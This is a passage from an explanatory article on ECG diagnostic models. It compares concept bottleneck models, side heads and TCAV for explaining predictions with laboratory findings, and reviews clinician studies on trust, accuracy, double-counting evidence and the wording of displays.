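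Findings from the ECG itself would be a more natural bottleneck. Jia and colleagues trained one for comparison, using 48 detailed ECG codes to predict the five broad diagnoses in PTB-XL. Its AUROC was 0.909, compared with 0.902 to 0.918 for four ordinary classifiers. But the codes are subcategories of the diagnoses, so a diagnosis of "conduction fault" might be explained only by naming the type of conduction fault. A bottleneck of measurements such as heart rate and QRS width would explain more.

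Another option is to keep the laboratory findings and add a bypass, a second route from the ECG to the diagnosis. Koh and colleagues warn that the bypass can carry information about the same findings. Suppose the woman's model gives creatinine a weight of 0.5 instead of 1.5, and a bypass supplies the missing 0.8 from apparent signs of kidney trouble in her ECG. Her heart-failure probability is still 71 per cent. But correcting her creatinine to normal now lowers it only to 62 per cent, instead of 43, because the bypass still adds 0.8 for a kidney problem she does not have.

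In its review of earlier work, *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a bypass built as a residual layer, which lets information that the concepts lack reach the prediction without passing through them. Havasi and colleagues use a more restrictive side channel, made up of a few extra yes-or-no concepts that the model learns without labels. The user can switch this channel off by averaging over its likely values given the known findings. The prediction then depends only on the named findings, usually with some loss of accuracy. In both designs, the information in the bypass can be hard to interpret.

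To build a post-hoc bottleneck, researchers freeze the encoder of a trained model, measure how far each embedding lies along a set of concept directions, such as CAVs, and train a simple new diagnosis layer on those measurements. They can add a residual layer to recover lost accuracy. For the ECG model, this would require only a moderate number of blood results for each abnormality. But the new layer replaces the old diagnosis head, so the explanations apply only to the new diagnoses, not to how the original head worked. The method also doesn't correct flawed concept directions, so a "creatinine" measurement could still partly reflect heart size.

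The table compares the three approaches for a finding such as high creatinine.

| | Side head | TCAV | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | Blood results for many training patients | Blood results for two groups of example patients, after training | Blood results for many training patients, ideally for every finding |
| What it tests | Whether the embedding contains information about creatinine, provided the encoder is the finished diagnostic one | Whether the diagnosis score responds to a direction associated with creatinine | How the diagnosis changes with the number named "creatinine"; the design guarantees that it depends only on such numbers |
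| Does correcting the finding change the diagnosis? | No | It offers no finding to correct for an individual patient | Yes, though a bypass can weaken the effect |
| Main way of misleading | Users take a finding that accompanies the diagnosis for a reason behind it | The direction also represents correlated conditions, such as an enlarged heart | The number carries other information, or lacks the meaning its name suggests |

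## Does seeing predicted findings help clinicians judge a diagnosis?

Fernandes and colleagues expect clinicians to find predicted laboratory abnormalities more intuitive than heat maps, but they did not show the predictions to any clinicians. Nobody appears to have done so since, for their model or any other that uses such predictions as explanations. The closest evidence comes from studies of other kinds of explanation, mostly for medical images.

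Those studies measure trust, which is how far clinicians say they would rely on a model; agreement, which is how often their final answer matches the model's; and accuracy, which is how often their final answer is right. Trust and agreement could rise by the same amount whether accuracy rises or falls. For example, clinicians might switch to the model's diagnosis for ten patients after seeing an explanation. If the model is right about eight of them and the clinicians had been right about the other two, six more patients get the correct diagnosis. If the model is right about only two and the clinicians had been right about the other eight, six fewer do.

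### Explanations from a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including blood results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

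The participants judged two cases without help, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. A random half of the participants also saw heat maps. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that one biased model rated patients aged 80 or older as highly likely to have pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

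Without help, the participants were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with each model.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, heat maps recovered about 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ranges from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heat maps may therefore reduce the harm, but probably don't eliminate it. The extra 1.5 points with the standard model could also be due to chance, since the two groups' confidence intervals overlap widely.

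Each participant saw only three biased predictions, and a clinician who used such a model for months might notice the pattern. But the maps did give participants grounds to doubt the model, because bone density is no reason to diagnose pneumonia.

Predicted laboratory abnormalities might not reveal that a diagnosis is biased. Suppose an ECG model has learned to diagnose heart failure from signs of old age. High creatinine is also more common in older people, so the model could predict it for many of the same patients. The clinician would see a biased diagnosis beside a finding that fits it, with no indication that the model had relied on age.

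### Trust can rise without better decisions

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies published up to March 2023. In five studies, explanations increased clinicians’ trust in AI. In three they had no clear effect, and in the other two they could raise or lower trust, depending on the explanation. The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten studies and noted that none tried to establish how much trust would be appropriate.

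Two of the studies show why trust is a poor substitute for the other outcomes. Naiseh and colleagues tested four types of explanation with 41 clinicians making chemotherapy decisions. The clinicians were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. Gaube and colleagues showed X-rays with and without annotations to 223 physicians. The annotations made non-radiologists more accurate but had no meaningful effect on their confidence in their diagnoses.

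Explanations can also lower trust in correct predictions. In the ECG study by Storås and colleagues, the two physicians trusted the model less after examining its heat maps, even though the model had classified all the mapped ECGs correctly. The physicians had expected the maps to highlight the same part of every heartbeat, but most did not. They also asked for the predicted probabilities, which the maps did not show.

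Findings in clinical language should at least be easier to understand. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested a system that explains its diagnoses in terms dermatologists use. Dermatologists trusted the system 17.52 per cent more than when it gave only a diagnosis, and they also became more confident. Their average trust rating was 7.55 when they agreed with the system's diagnosis and 4.8 when they disagreed. The researchers also assessed accuracy, but in their abstract they claim an advantage over unexplained AI only for confidence and trust.

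The system is meant to close what its designers call the "interpretability gap". When a heat map highlights part of a mole, the dermatologist has to work out what matters there, and if she finds a suspicious feature, she will tend to assume that the model used it. A named finding such as "high creatinine" has a clear meaning, but when it comes from a side head, the clinician still has to guess whether the diagnosis depends on it.

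Later evidence on explanations that use clinical concepts is somewhat encouraging but thin. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations for medical images. Only six tested concept-based explanations, and the largest of these had 46 clinicians. In several studies, concept-based explanations and explanations by example were associated with better clinician opinions and better objective measures. Heat maps and similar methods more often improved opinions, but their effects on decisions were less clear. The reviewers call this research "methodologically fragile" and rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias.

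Few experiments separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) did so by adding first a model's predictions and then explanations as clinicians estimated gestational age, the length of a pregnancy so far. The predictions reduced the clinicians' errors. Adding explanations did not significantly change how much they relied on the model or said they trusted it, although their confidence continued to rise. That rise may have come from doing the task a third time.

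Clinicians want explanations. In a survey of acute-care staff, *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), 79 per cent agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, while only 47 per cent agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. Nurses and physicians in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026) also rated explanations as important, before and after seeing examples. These answers reflect preferences, and clinicians can like an explanation that does not improve their diagnoses.

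### Counting one ECG twice

A predicted abnormality that fits the diagnosis may add no evidence for it, because the model has already used the same ECG to make the diagnosis. It can still look like a second piece of evidence, since doctors routinely combine evidence from different sources. A high creatinine result from an actual blood test, for example, would add to the evidence from an ECG.

An invented example shows the size of the mistake. Of 1,000 breathless patients, 200 have heart failure. The model diagnoses heart failure in 160 of them and, wrongly, in 160 of the other 800. A patient with this diagnosis therefore has a 50 per cent chance of having heart failure.

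The model also predicts high creatinine for 60 per cent of patients with heart failure and 30 per cent of those without. A clinician who knows these figures might reason that the finding doubles the odds of heart failure, from 1:1 to 2:1, which would raise the probability to 67 per cent.

But suppose both heads respond to the same pattern in the ECG. The model predicts high creatinine for 70 per cent of the patients it diagnoses with heart failure and 20 per cent of the rest, whether or not they have the disease. The overall figures are still 60 and 30 per cent, but of the patients with both outputs, 112 have heart failure and 112 do not. The probability of heart failure is therefore still 50 per cent, and a clinician who raises it because of the creatinine prediction is counting the same ECG evidence twice.

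Now suppose the laboratory measures everyone's creatinine, and it is again high in 60 per cent of patients with heart failure and 30 per cent of those without. Suppose also that creatinine is unrelated to the ECG pattern among patients with the same true diagnosis. Of the patients the model diagnosed with heart failure, 96 with the disease and 48 without it have high creatinine, so a high measurement does raise the probability of heart failure, to 67 per cent.

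Real models probably lie between these extremes, since a laboratory head may pick up some information that the diagnosis head misses. Hospitals could measure this by checking whether the diagnosis score and the predicted abnormality together give a better diagnosis than the score alone.

The diagnosis and the predicted findings can also share an error, since both come from the same ECG. If a nurse attaches the electrodes in the wrong places or files the ECG under another patient's name, both predictions may be wrong in ways that fit together. The woman in the emergency department might appear to have heart failure and failing kidneys because the ECG in her record came from the man in the next bed, who has both. Her blood test would not be affected by this error because it doesn't depend on the ECG.

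The problem is worse when a model predicts several abnormalities. Liu and colleagues used their model to estimate a prognostic score that doctors normally calculate from two blood results, C-reactive protein and albumin. Deaths in hospital rose from 1.6 per cent of admissions with the lowest predicted score to 7.7 per cent of those with the highest, which required the model to predict both high C-reactive protein and low albumin. Yet the predicted score matched the score from real blood tests for only 611 of 1,214 ECGs. They suggest that the link with deaths may partly reflect general severity of illness. A clinician who saw "high C-reactive protein" and "low albumin" could therefore be right to worry about the patient even if both predictions were wrong.

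### Checking the finding with a blood test

The main practical advantage of a predicted laboratory abnormality is that it is unusually easy to verify. If a model predicts high creatinine, a blood test can confirm or refute the prediction within hours. A cardiologist can examine the part of an ECG that a heat map highlights, but no test of the patient can show whether the highlighting was correct. Predictions that can be tested fit the approach to AI that one clinician in the acute-care survey described as "trust, but verify".

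Some evidence suggests that clinicians follow up predictions of this kind. Shaulian and colleagues describe EAGLE, a randomised trial in primary care in which some clinicians received an ECG model's predictions of low ejection fraction. Clinicians with access to the predictions ordered more ultrasound scans for patients the model had flagged, without a substantial rise in scans overall, and diagnosed more cases within 90 days. The trial did not establish whether patients did better. The prediction was also the model's main output rather than an explanation for another output, but the trial suggests that a predicted blood result could help a clinician decide whom to test first.

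The benefit would depend on the test. Most emergency patients have their creatinine measured anyway, so predicting it would help only until the result arrived. Doctors order NT-proBNP much less often, and predicting a high level could prompt a test the patient would not otherwise have had.

If the woman's creatinine comes back normal, the predicted finding was wrong, but the diagnosis may still be right. With a side head, the result does not change her heart-failure score, whereas a concept bottleneck model would let the doctor enter the result and update the diagnosis.

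The doctor's own estimate may still change, because creatinine is related to heart failure in patients even if the model does not use that relationship. In the invented example, 64 of the 160 correctly diagnosed patients and 112 of the 160 wrongly diagnosed ones have normal creatinine, so a normal result lowers the probability of heart failure from 50 to 36 per cent. The result would justify the same change even if the model had not predicted creatinine.

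A single failed prediction is also weak evidence of a problem with the model or the recording. At the accuracy Fernandes and colleagues report, most predictions of an uncommon abnormality would be false even with a working model and a good recording. A normal creatinine also does not prove that the kidneys are healthy, because creatinine can take a day or more to rise after they begin to fail.

If the woman's creatinine comes back high, as the model predicted, the doctor may place too much trust in its diagnosis of heart failure. A model can predict creatinine well and heart failure badly, and the blood result does not show that the diagnosis depended on creatinine. The high creatinine is still evidence about the patient, and the doctor can use it as she would any other blood result.

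This temptation could grow with experience. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), a study of Australian critical-care clinicians, distinguishes initial trust, based on how useful a tool seems, from later trust, based on how useful it has proved. Clinicians would see every day whether the laboratory predictions were right, but might not learn for weeks whether a diagnosis was correct. They could come to trust the diagnoses because of the model's record on blood tests.

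### Wording the display

The message beside the woman's diagnosis could be "heart failure, because creatinine is high" or "heart failure; the same ECG also suggests high creatinine".

The first states a prediction as a fact about her blood and gives that fact as the reason for the diagnosis, and the evidence supports neither claim. A blood test could confirm the creatinine, but "because" would still be unsupported, since Fernandes and colleagues have no evidence that the model's diagnosis depends on it. In their own suggested wording, "it's doing so as it also is predicting", the word "as" could mean "while" or "because", and a hurried reader may well choose "because".

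The second message is acceptable if the laboratory head has predicted creatinine reasonably well in similar patients. If the model predicts an abnormality little better than chance, even "suggests" is too strong, and the display should omit the finding.

A third wording, "because the model predicts high creatinine", would be accurate for a concept bottleneck model, since it would describe how the model computed the diagnosis. Her actual creatinine would still be unknown.

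The word "also" in the second message might encourage double counting, so the display could add that the finding is not separate evidence for heart failure. It could also give the probability that the finding is correct, as the physicians in the heat-map study wanted, and mark the finding as "predicted, not measured". If that probability were only one in six, the hospital might reasonably decide not to show the finding. When the blood result arrives, it should replace the prediction, with a note that the heart-failure score does not take the result into account.

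Nobody seems to have tested these wordings with clinicians. A trial could randomly assign them to see the diagnosis alone, the diagnosis with "because creatinine is high", or the diagnosis with "the same ECG also suggests high creatinine". The most informative cases would be those in which the diagnosis is wrong but the predicted creatinine fits it. If clinicians accepted more of these wrong diagnoses with either message than with the diagnosis alone, that explanation would be harmful, even if they said they trusted it.
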